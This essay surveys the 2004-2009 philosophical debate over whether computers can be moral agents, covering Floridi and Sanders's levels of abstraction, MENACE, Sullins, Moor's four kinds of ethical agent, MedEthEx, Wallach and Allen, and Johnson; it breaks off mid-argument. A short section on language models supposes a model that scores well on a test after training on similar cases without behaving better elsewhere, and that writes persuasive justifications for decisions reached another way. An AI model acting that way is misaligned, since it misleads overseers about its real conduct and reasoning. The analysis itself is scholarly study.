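# The early debate over whether computers can be moral agents

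## What a moral agent is, and the 2004 case for counting software as one

A moral agent is something whose actions can be morally right or wrong. On most accounts it can also be responsible for them, so that people may fittingly praise or blame it. Between 2004 and 2009, philosophers and computer ethicists argued over whether a computer could be a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) held in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that some software already was. Deborah Johnson answered that computers cannot intend to act, and Kenneth Himma argued that a moral agent has to be conscious. James Moor, and later Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, cared less about whether machines counted as moral agents than about how well they could handle moral considerations. The dispute mattered in practice because it is often hard to say who is at fault when software does harm.

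### Agents, patients and blame

A moral patient, the counterpart of a moral agent, is something that one can wrong, or whose good counts morally for its own sake. An ordinary adult is both an agent and a patient, while an infant is only a patient. It would be wrong to hurt the infant, but the infant does nothing wrong when it pokes its father in the eye. On most views, a dog is also only a patient. The infant will probably become a moral agent and the dog will not, but that doesn't change what either is now. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts with a purpose, but nobody seriously accuses it of theft.

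An earthquake can cause harm without being a moral agent, and a moral agent can cause harm without being morally responsible for it. For example, a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van is not to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most analyses of responsibility share at least three conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and chose freely. The driver could not have known what would happen, but is still a moral agent, because moral agency is a lasting trait while responsibility is judged separately for each event.

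On the standard account, a moral agent acts from mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and chooses freely among its possible actions. It also knows right from wrong well enough to guide its choices.

The software of 2004 seemed to meet none of these requirements. Floridi and Sanders denied that a moral agent has to meet any of them, and called the resulting view "mind-less morality".

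### Levels of abstraction

Moral philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, which people do, such as war and torture, and natural evil, which happens without anyone doing it, such as floods and famine. Floridi and Sanders, then both in the Information Ethics Group at Oxford, had questioned this division three years earlier. *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics* (2001) argued that autonomous programs produce a hybrid, artificial evil, that fits neither class well. If artificial evil exists, the next question is what sort of agent does it.

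Floridi and Sanders base their 2004 answer on a concept from computer science, the level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of observable features that someone chooses for describing a system. Each observable is a variable with a definite range of possible values and a statement of what it stands for. In their example, we overhear three people discussing what is probably a car. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers, says the engine is not the original and the body has new paint. Carole, an economist, says it holds its value but spare parts are expensive. They describe it differently because they use different sets of observables, and none of them is mistaken.

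On this view, some questions, including whether something is an agent, have no answer until one chooses a level of abstraction. Alan Turing had treated intelligence the same way in 1950. He first settled what the judge could observe, a typed conversation, and then asked whether a machine passed. Floridi and Sanders deny that this makes everything relative, because one can compare and rank levels, for example by how informative they are or how well they explain the data.

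They then treat any system as a set of states with rules that carry it from one state to the next. At a given level, the system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other, as when a program takes input and gives output.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

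Someone watching a rock through a video camera for half a minute would see none of these properties. A pendulum would show only autonomy. A person would show all three, and so would a company at a suitable level of abstraction.

### The matchbox machine

Adaptability is the hardest criterion to define, and Floridi and Sanders illustrate it with MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, its inventor, Michie (1963), describes making this trial-and-error device from matchboxes and coloured beads and later simulating it on a Pegasus 2 computer.

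The machine has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it might have to move, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each box holds beads whose colours stand for the open squares. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. After a loss, the operator leaves out the bead drawn from each box. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one more of its colour, and after a win, with three more. The beads for bad moves gradually run out, and after enough games the machine no longer loses.

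Whether MENACE counts as an agent depends on how much of its play is observed. Someone who watches one game sees a system that responds to its opponent and whose moves don't seem to be determined by anything outside it, so it is interactive and autonomous. But there is no sign of learning in a single game, so at this level MENACE is not adaptive. Someone who watches a long series of games sees the results improve and infers that the rule behind the moves is changing. At this level MENACE meets all three criteria and is an agent.

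Someone who opens the boxes and reads the manual can see that the rule never changed. It was always to draw a bead at random from the box and then adjust the beads. Only the number of beads changed, so what looked like a new rule was a new state under the old one. Seen this way, the system is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

For ordinary software, Floridi and Sanders prefer the level of abstraction at which MENACE is an agent. That level leaves out the code, which they consider appropriate because users of modern programs can seldom read it. At this level, a mail filter that learns its owner's preferences is an agent.

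### Two carers in a hospital

Floridi and Sanders hold that an action is open to moral assessment if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as any agent capable of such an action. They intend this definition to be neutral between theories that judge acts by their results and theories that judge them by their intentions.

They then describe two carers, H and W, as a security camera might show them. Both record data about a patient, use old and new information to make decisions about the room, such as changing its temperature, and revise their procedures based on which treatments worked and which failed. H kills the patient and W cures her. One carer is a human being and the other is an artificial agent. They argue that a reader who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

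By itself, this is a weak argument against the standard account, because the camera leaves out exactly what that account requires. A forged banknote may look the same as a real one through a shop window, but that does not make them worth the same. Floridi and Sanders know that an opponent will want to add to the list of observables, so their case depends mostly on their replies to four proposed additions.

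The first extra condition proposed for moral agency is having goals. Floridi and Sanders reply that software can behave in a goal-directed way, so both carers would still qualify if this condition were added. That seems right, at least for goals that show in behaviour.

A harder objection is that a moral agent must intend its actions and know that it is performing them. Floridi and Sanders call such mental states a nice but unnecessary condition. They argue that nobody has direct access to another's mind, and that an analysis should rest on what can be observed at its chosen level of abstraction. In their view, whether the agent meant to do good or harm matters later, when one asks about responsibility. They add that a consequentialist could still treat people as sources of welfare and harm even if people were zombies with no inner life.

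The argument from access is weak. Courts have no direct access to intentions either, but they infer them every day because they think intentions matter. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, also uses the zombie comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that algorithms are a kind of functional moral zombie, and that because they feel nothing, they lack the moral understanding that both autonomy and accountability require.

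Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents are free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. Both claims are shaky. By their own account, a system typically looks non-deterministic because the level of abstraction leaves out the facts that would settle its next step. MENACE, for example, looks freer to a spectator than to someone who knows the order of the beads. The second claim assumes that the system chooses, which is the point in dispute.

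Floridi and Sanders think that only the last objection, from responsibility, has real strength. They grant that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. The objector concludes that calling a program a "moral agent" is empty, since a moral agent must be something that could in principle stand trial. Floridi and Sanders answer that this reduces all moral assessment to praise and blame. Parents correct small children long before the children are responsible for anything. When a search-and-rescue dog saves a life, people rightly identify it as the source of something good, even though the dog is only playing a game. Oedipus killed his father despite doing his best not to, so he was the source of the evil but was not to blame for it.

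These examples are the best part of the case, I think it is fair to say, for a distinction between sources and culprits.

They give less support for calling something a moral agent, because most people who hold the standard account would readily say that the dog did good without being one.

### Accountable but not to blame

Floridi and Sanders therefore distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a morally good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible as well, it needs the right intentional states, meaning states that are about something, such as beliefs and intentions. In everyday use, being accountable means owing someone an explanation, but a rescue dog or a mail filter can be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense without owing one.

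Floridi and Sanders hold that accountability doesn't depend on mental states, so they can measure an agent's morality by its conduct. They define a threshold function that combines the values of the observables into a single value, and people set a tolerance, which is the highest value allowed. For a mail filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it misplaces. For an advanced hospital thermostat, it could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. An agent is good if it always stays within the tolerance and evil if any of its actions exceeds it. This notion of evil is so thin that it can cover even MENACE. Suppose a company sells a game with MENACE as the opponent, and the product will fail if MENACE is too easy to beat. MENACE then behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable period of learning.

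Instead of blame, they propose a scale of censure modelled on what societies do with people. The mildest step is to monitor and modify the program (maintenance). The next is to move it to a disconnected part of the network, and the last is to delete it without a backup. None of these steps is punishment. Anti-virus software does something similar when it offers to repair, quarantine or delete a file. They also suggest that it may be time to consider agencies to police artificial agents.

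The motive for the proposal is the difficulty of finding a human who is at fault. Teams write software, managers make decisions as important as the programmers', some components are bought ready-made, and other programs generate some of the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic case, a radiation machine called the Therac-25. Over two years in the 1980s, it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and an inadequate response to accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

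But the Therac-25 did not learn from its patients. It fails the test of adaptability, so it was not an agent, and the scheme offers no particular help in the case that best shows the need for it. Nor did anyone need a theory of artificial agents to switch the machine off. The problem of many contributors and the problem of software that learns overlap only partly, but Floridi and Sanders tend to treat them as one.

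Floridi and Sanders call for a better account of the duties of software's creators, and they do not excuse those creators from responsibility. But they count it as an advantage of treating software as a moral agent that people will be less inclined to assign responsibility "at any cost". Critics such as Johnson fear that attention will shift away from the humans who build and deploy the machine.

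### When someone reads the code

It is odd for moral status to depend on what the observer can see. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, count this dependence among the theory's serious difficulties and prefer the standard account partly because of it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, develop the objection from the designer's side. They model an artificial agent as controlled by a table of rules, and compare what the user sees with what the designer sees. If the agent cannot modify its table, the designer can see that it clearly differs from a human being. They argue that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. In their view, the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table and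 meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set.

One could fairly reply, on behalf of Floridi and Sanders, that human agency also disappears when a person is described in enough detail, because the description then covers only cells and chemistry. If this disqualified MENACE as an agent, it would disqualify humans too.

But this reply also applies to people. If a neuroscientist could trace every change in a patient's brain as the lawful update of an earlier state, then by the reasoning that applied to the open matchboxes, the patient would no longer be adaptive at the neuroscientist's level, and so would not be a moral agent there. Most people would say that the patient is still a moral agent and that the neuroscientist has merely learned how the patient's brain works. But if knowing how a thing works does not stop it from being an agent, then MENACE should remain an agent with its boxes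 open, and the definition of adaptability needs to be revised.

Preferring the user's level because users cannot read the code creates a further problem. A company could then turn an agent into a non-agent by publishing the code, without changing anything the program does. Secrecy should not determine whether software is an agent, and the company may benefit if it does. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, also treat agency as a status that can vary with the observer and the setting. They point to an incentive to convince the public that AI models are agents, since this can shift blame from corporations and developers onto opaque neural networks.

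Language models raise the same difficulty. Formosa and colleagues start from the three criteria and judge that systems such as ChatGPT fall short, because they rely on static data and do not adapt to new contexts. Someone who sees only a long conversation might disagree, because the model's later answers improve after the user corrects it. But an observer who knows that the model receives the earlier conversation again as input sees a fixed rule working on a longer text. The transcript has the same role here as the beads in MENACE. Floridi still speaks of agency in such cases. Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI as a new kind of agency that works without understanding or intention.

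How much this matters depends on the label's purpose. If the label only identifies the source of harm so that someone can step in, it can depend on the level of abstraction without much damage. The patient is dead at every level, and one can quarantine a program without reading it. But a label that depends on the level cannot justify reducing the makers' responsibility, because they are best placed to see the program's workings. Brey (2014) suggests dropping the label and treating artifacts that make a moral difference as "moral factors" in a larger arrangement, since one can study their influence without calling them agents.

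### Sullins's middle position

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on Floridi and Sanders but requires more of a moral agent. He begins with guide dogs. People breed and train them for human purposes, so they are a technology in a broad sense, but the usual picture of a user, a tool and a victim does not fit them. People praise both the trainer and the dog. No robot in 2006 was nearly as capable as a guide dog, but Sullins thought some already had more in common with the dog than with a hammer. He excludes remotely controlled machines because their operators do the moral reasoning.

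He argues that a robot is a moral agent if, at a reasonable level of abstraction, it meets three conditions. First, it is significantly autonomous, in the engineer's sense that no other agent directly controls it. Second, its behaviour is so complex that one has to explain it by some predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. Third, it acts in a way that makes sense only if one assumes that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. The intentions and beliefs may be merely apparent. His example, which was not available when he wrote, is a robot nurse that works without direct control, seems to act deliberately and understands its role in caring for the patient.

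This is much stricter than the 2004 position. Bacteria and computer viruses are autonomous in Sullins's sense but fail the other two tests, and a mail filter would presumably fail at least the third. Sullins's account is still much looser than the standard one, since it requires neither consciousness nor free will. He argues against requiring free will by discussing PERI, a robot in Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory that either holds a globe or drops it, depending on its program. Bringsjord argues that a random element would make PERI unpredictable without making it free. Sullins answers that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way, so people may also fail any test that PERI fails for this reason. This is a good reason not to demand too much freedom, but it does not show that PERI has as much freedom as people do.

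Sullins's account has the same problem with levels of abstraction, since an engineer who has the robot's program may never need to mention intentions to explain what it does. He partly addresses this by calling a robot a "robust" moral agent if it looks autonomous from many points of view. The modest robots of his day, he says, are moral agents only in a limited sense, at some levels but not others. Agreement across levels is a better ground for moral status than one convenient level, but he does not say how many levels have to agree, or which ones.

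Sullins is also more careful than Floridi and Sanders about where blame goes. He holds the programmers of an autonomous robot somewhat responsible for its conduct, much as parents are for a child's. He compares less capable robots used in police work and war to guard dogs. Most of the praise or blame for what such a robot does belongs to its owners and operators, and the gravest moral decision is whether to use one at all. He also thinks that agency brings rights, and that even a machine with only autonomy and apparent intentions deserves enough consideration that one would need a good reason to destroy it. Floridi and Sanders would treat deleting a harmful program without a backup as maintenance, whereas Sullins would want a justification, though he does not explain what the machine itself would lose.

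## Moor's four kinds of ethical agent and Wallach and Allen's degrees of machine morality

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought useful work on moral machines could go ahead before anyone settled what a moral agent is. In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), he sorted machines by how ethics enters into what they do. Wendell Wallach, who lectured on bioethics at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, took a similarly practical approach in *Moral Machines* (2009). Machine ethics, the subject of both works, is about getting machines themselves to behave well, whereas most of computer ethics is about how people use computers.

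### Four kinds of ethical agent

An *ethical impact agent* is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey, which reduced the need for enslaved boys to ride racing camels in Qatar. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor adds that even a digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The consequences can turn bad without any change in the machine. For example, a program that stored only the last two digits of the year began comparing dates incorrectly in 2000.

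An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine with ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's instruments warn the pilot when the ground or another plane is too close. Moor calls this a built-in virtue, and a machine can also have a built-in vice, as when a virus makes a computer send spam.

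An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in various situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor considered such machines futuristic. He pointed to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. He also imagined a robot that would distribute aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and decide whom to help first.

A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

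Moor says that explicit agents act *from* ethics, while lesser ones act only *according to* it, a distinction that comes from Immanuel Kant. A shopkeeper acts according to duty if he gives the right change because cheating would drive customers away, and from duty if he gives it because he owes it to the customer. A cash machine also gives the right money, but it does not use any principle about what customers are owed. An explicit agent would use such a principle to help decide what to do.

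However, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, loosens this requirement. He writes that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. This is a large concession, because the calculating shopkeeper also acts as if he had a principle of honesty.

### The bright-line arguments

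Many people see a bright line between full ethical agents and everything else. Moor distinguishes two arguments for this line, which can be combined. The first is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents. The second is that no machine can become a full ethical agent, because none can have consciousness, intentionality and free will. He concludes that neither argument rules out machine ethics.

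The argument that only full ethical agents count and the argument that no machine can become one each leave room for ethical machines when taken alone. If only full agents count, a future machine might still become one, and if no machine can, there are still three lesser kinds to build. But someone who accepts both arguments has ruled machines out completely, so Moor needs a separate reason to reject at least one of them. He treats whether a machine could be a full ethical agent as an open and speculative question, so his case depends on showing that something less than a full agent can do ethics.

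Moor compares ethics with chess. A chess computer has no consciousness but plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well. Its moves are causally determined, but no one would say that this prevents it from playing championship chess. Moor suspects that people think ethics requires free will because humans have to overcome temptation and self-interest. A robot might have no such temptations, and would then be more like an angel than a person.

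The comparison with chess supports less than Moor wants. It makes it plausible that an unconscious machine could do what ethics requires, but it doesn't show that a machine could do so for ethical reasons. The rules of chess settle what counts as winning, so anyone can judge a move without knowing anything about the player. Ethics has no agreed measure of success, and on many views the reason for an act is part of what one judges. For example, someone who visits a sick aunt only to get into her will does the right thing for the wrong reason.

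Moor's proposed test, which is to ask the robot to justify its decisions, partly closes this gap. If its justifications are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, Moor would infer, by ordinary induction, that it is competent in that area. Competence would not by itself give it the right to decide. Even if a robot would choose a woman's next meal very well, she could reasonably prefer to choose for herself.

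Moor asks how anyone would praise or punish a robot. He allows that robots might learn through praise and punishment, as people do. His more direct answer is that people could hold a faulty robot causally responsible for what it did and then repair it, since robots that are not full agents would have no rights. This is close to Floridi and Sanders's accountability without responsibility. But one could say the same of a faulty brake, and Moor does not say which humans should answer for the fault.

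One could also object that Moor never defines a moral agent. He lists kinds of *ethical* agent, but the lowest kind includes a watch, and he doesn't explain why a watch is an agent when a falling rock is not. His defenders can reply that the scheme only has to sort machines by how they handle ethical information, which doesn't require a definition of "agent". The reply is fair, but then the scheme cannot settle whether computers are moral agents. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings are moral agents could accept all four of Moor's categories and call only the last kind moral agents. The philosopher Misselhorn, by contrast, calls some artificial systems moral agents in a basic sense, though she agrees with Moor that they fall short of full ethical agency.

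### A program for refused treatment

Moor thought explicit agents were still some way off, but a small one already existed. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

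The team had started with a simpler program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, the user entered how much pleasure or displeasure it would cause (from +2 to −2) and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added the products and recommended the action with the highest total. The team abandoned the underlying theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, which one should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, and the team wanted a machine to learn one.

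MedEthEx weighs three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. It rates each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, that is, informed and free of pressures such as pain, irrational fear or lack of money, and +1 if it is not. Three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them. In the table, the rating for trying again comes first in each pair.

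| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
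| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts one action's ratings from the other's. For the antibiotic, subtracting the ratings for trying again from those for accepting the refusal gives −4 on avoiding harm, −4 on doing good and +3 on autonomy. The program then searches for minimum differences that pick out the right action in every training case and never the wrong one. The resulting rule has four clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any of them. One clause is satisfied if the action is ahead by at least 3 on autonomy, whatever the other ratings are. A lead of 3 is possible only when the refusal is fully autonomous, so a fully autonomous refusal always stands. Another clause is satisfied if the action is ahead by at least 1 on avoiding harm and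 behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

Suppose a patient refuses, out of irrational fear, a treatment that would prevent severe harm and somewhat improve her life. Compared with accepting the refusal, trying again scores 4 higher on preventing harm, 2 higher on doing good, and 2 lower on respecting autonomy. These differences satisfy the rule's clause about harm, so the program advises the health worker to try again. The full rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

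The rule gave the right answer in the 14 cases the program had not been trained on. Anderson and colleagues take this as evidence that machines can help make ethics more precise, and they note that the rule fits Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help. But nine of the 18 cases depend only on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and the health worker has to judge that before the program can give an answer. The hardest moral question in the table is probably whether a man who denies his cancer is exercising his autonomy or has lost it, and MedEthEx takes the answer as an input. The answers counted as right also came from ethicists, and the team accepts that the program can learn only where experts agree.

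MedEthEx still meets Moor's description of an explicit ethical agent within the one type of dilemma it handles, because it applies a general principle to new cases and anyone can read that principle.

### Autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen place machines along two dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is roughly how much a machine does without direct human oversight. Ethical sensitivity is its capacity to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and take them into account. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx is nearly the reverse, since it weighs moral considerations but leaves every action to a human.

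As a machine moves up these dimensions, it passes from operational morality to functional morality, with full moral agency at the far end. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Allen says the boundaries are not meant to be sharp. With operational morality, the designers make nearly all the moral decisions in advance, which they can do when the machine works in a closed environment with few options. In a more open environment, nobody can list every situation beforehand, so the machine has to pick out what matters morally and choose accordingly. Wallach and Allen call this capacity functional morality, whether or not the machine has a mind.

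The scheme grew out of a worry that machines were gaining autonomy faster than ethical sensitivity. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) describe how Allen once drove from Texas to California and didn't use a particular credit card until he bought petrol near the Pacific. The card company's computer flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was almost 2,000 miles from his home, and blocked the card. Allen had to telephone a human to have the block removed. Little was at stake, but Allen and his colleagues ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

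There are two basic ways to make a machine more morally sensitive. In a top-down design, engineers program in an ethical theory or a set of rules. Because these are explicit, people can use them to explain the machine's decisions. But it is hard to write rules specific enough for every situation, and some theories require more information than any machine could gather. A strict utilitarian machine, for example, would have to predict all the consequences of each option. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from experience or through simulated evolution. It can cope better with new situations, but it may be impossible to tell why it did what it did.

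Allen recommends a hybrid in which training gives the machine sound immediate reactions and principles serve to evaluate the results afterwards. A robot should be willing to borrow a tool without asking in some cases, because doing so is sometimes acceptable or even obligatory. But if it learned that it had wronged the tool's owner, it should retrain its reactions or revise its principles. Allen concedes that this last step may be science fiction.

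According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Machines* is too pessimistic about rules. Luís Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already programmed a version of the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from harm that is merely foreseen. They chose it because it fits the judgments that people in many populations make about runaway trolleys. So a top-down design can work in a narrow area. MedEthEx is a partial example too, because its principle is explicit even though a machine learned it.

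### The postponed question

Allen, Wallach and Smit set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical. They want machines that act as if they were moral agents, and they disagree among themselves about whether the right program could give a computer a mind. They put the question off because driverless trains were already running in 2006, and a train that cannot take people on the track into account is dangerous whether or not machines can have minds. Wallach makes the same point in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, arguing that even if some theorists are right that robots cannot be true moral decision-makers, someone still has to make the robots safe.

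That is a good reason for engineers to get on with their work, but the question of blame can't be put off, because courts and victims need an answer after the first accident. Allen and colleagues answer provisionally that a machine that ignorantly causes harm may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, "although its designers might be at fault". They also observe that hundreds of engineers may contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. Saying that the designers might be at fault does not remove this difficulty, which led Floridi and Sanders to look for responsibility elsewhere.

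In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen say that working out who is accountable after the fact does not solve the technical problem of building a machine that chooses well. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* answers that rules about responsibility often determine what engineers build. For example, data recorders were increasingly common in trucks but rare in private cars. A haulage company wants to know what its drivers did, while private drivers have little interest in recording evidence against themselves. If the law made robot owners liable, one might expect more robots to keep records that a court could use.

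Some critics fear that calling machines "agents" helps people escape responsibility. Allen takes the fear seriously, but hopes the phrase "artificial moral agent" is jarring enough to make users wary. He offers no evidence that it has this effect, and people get used to odd phrases quickly.

### Whether anyone should build them

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins criticized the project of building artificial moral agents in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They examined six reasons machine ethicists had given for it: that such machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, that the public will not trust machines without them, that they will prevent immoral use, that they will reason better than humans, and that building them will teach us about human morality.

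They answer the claim that moral machines are inevitable by distinguishing between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. The Corti system listens to telephone calls and estimates the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. Lives depend on its estimates, but a human makes the final decision, so Corti needs no ethics of its own. A therapy dog likewise does valuable work without any moral reasoning.

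*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies that disagree with each other. Michael and Susan Anderson consider it inevitable only that people will build autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They would keep humans in charge wherever the ethics is in dispute, and would blame designers and builders for a machine's bad behaviour. Fabio Fossa argues that if a task takes moral agency when a human does it, automating the task gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone intended it. Ben Byford adds that a self-driving car often has no time to consult a human. Adam Poulsen wants moral reasoning in care robots, which have to adapt to each patient's values, but probably not in surgical robots, where reconsidering the ethics mid-operation could injure someone. Alan Winfield studies artificial moral agents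 to learn about moral behaviour, but doubts that using them in the real world is wise.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that danger alone does not create a need for moral reasoning. Lifts, for example, never have to choose whom to hit, because their shafts keep bystanders out of the way. But this kind of safeguard requires someone to know in advance what the machine will do and where. Fossa's argument is stronger for a general-purpose system, because its users keep giving it tasks that its makers never considered.

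### Applying the schemes to a language model

Large language models are systems of this kind. Moor thought the most serious obstacle was computers' lack of common sense, which these models have largely overcome. Developers use alignment training to make them behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether a trained model acts from principles or merely reacts.

Suppose a model misbehaves on a test of fictional dilemmas, and its developer tries two remedies on separate copies. The developer trains the first copy on cases like those in the test, and it then does well on the test but behaves no better elsewhere. The developer trains the second copy to advise people on ethical dilemmas and explain the advice, and it then behaves better both on the test and in situations unlike any in its training.

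The first copy resembles Moor's implicit agent, reacting suitably to familiar types of situation. The second behaves as if it had learned something general. Under the 2007 standard, an explicit agent need only act as if it had principles that it adapts to new situations, so the second copy would count as explicit, at least across the situations tested.

It would be harder to show that the second copy acts from ethics in the sense that first interested Moor. In MedEthEx, one can read the rule and trace how it produces the decision. Good behaviour in new situations does not show that a language model applies a principle, because more varied training might have produced a broad habit instead. Moor thought a robot's justifications would be the most convincing evidence of its competence, but they don't help much here, because a language model has learned from an enormous number of human justifications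 and can write a persuasive one for a decision it reached in some other way.

The improvement might also carry over to only some new situations. A single model could then be an explicit ethical agent in some areas and an implicit one, or worse, in others. Moor's scheme allows for this, since he expected robots to be competent at some ethical decisions and not others.

For Wallach and Allen, uneven sensitivity is a problem because autonomy does not vary along with it. A user can give the same model a question to answer or a long task to carry out unattended, and its sensitivity may fail during the task, when nobody is checking. Training that combines examples with a written statement of principles is roughly a hybrid in their sense. Wallach and Vallor complain in *Moral machines: From value alignment to embodied virtue* that alignment research tends to replace ethical concepts with utility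 functions and preferences that have no ethical significance of their own. If the training includes advice about ethical dilemmas, it partly escapes this complaint, because such advice is full of ethical concepts. But in the example of the two copies, the developer notices the misbehaviour and chooses the new training, whereas Allen had hoped for a machine that would do both for itself. As long as people at the company do that work, they are the obvious people to ask when the model causes harm.

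## Johnson's argument that computers cannot intend to act

Deborah Johnson, who worked on technology and society at the University of Virginia, thought that the people behind a machine are always part of what it does. In *Computer systems* (2006), she objects that the debate had forced everyone to say either that computers are moral agents or that morality has nothing to do with them. She holds that they are moral entities, which are part of moral action but are not moral agents by themselves. She first argues that computers cannot intend to act, as every moral agent must, and then explains what their designers put into them. The second argument does not depend on the first and is stronger.

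### Five conditions for an action

Johnson starts from the standard account of agency, drawing on her earlier work with the philosopher Thomas Powers. On this account, behaviour is an action, and so open to moral evaluation, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. These are mental states, and one of them must be an *intending to act*.
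2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event and directs it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, which the action can help or harm.

Anyone who wants to call computers moral agents can reject this list, as Floridi and Sanders did, or accept it and try to show that computers meet its conditions. Johnson thinks computers meet all but the first. A computer does something outwardly when it changes the pixels on a screen, makes a sound or alters another machine. Its internal states cause these events and direct them at a result. The effects can reach a patient, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine. Although a computer's internal states are as physical as its outward ones, Johnson argues that the line between them is no harder to draw than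 it is for people, whose brains and arms are both physical too.

Johnson gives two reasons why computers fail the first condition. They have no mental states, and even if their states could be described as mental, none would be an intention to act.

Johnson discusses mental states only briefly. She thinks that people who say a computer "believes" something are using a metaphor, and that stretching the word "mental" to fit computers only blurs what moral agency is. She also warns against confusing a model with the thing it represents, so a program that represents moral thought is not automatically an example of it. The warning fits a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, but not a simulated sum, which is still a sum. Johnson does not explain why simulated moral thought is more like the storm than the sum.

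Johnson puts more weight on intending to act because she thinks it comes from the agent's freedom, and that morality makes no sense without freedom. People don't blame someone for sneezing, for example, because sneezing is involuntary.

### John and Jack

Johnson explains intending to act with a story about two men. John believes that Mary is about to do something reprehensible and wants to stop her. He picks up a gun and shoots. Jack has the same beliefs and desires, and a gun within reach, but does nothing. Their beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and she connects this to their freedom, because John chose to pull the trigger. She admits that this non-deterministic side of human behaviour is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks that moral accountability is coherent only because of it.

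Johnson's argument is at least right that deciding involves more than wanting and believing, whatever one thinks about free will. A woman can want to ring her brother and know where the phone is without deciding to ring him.

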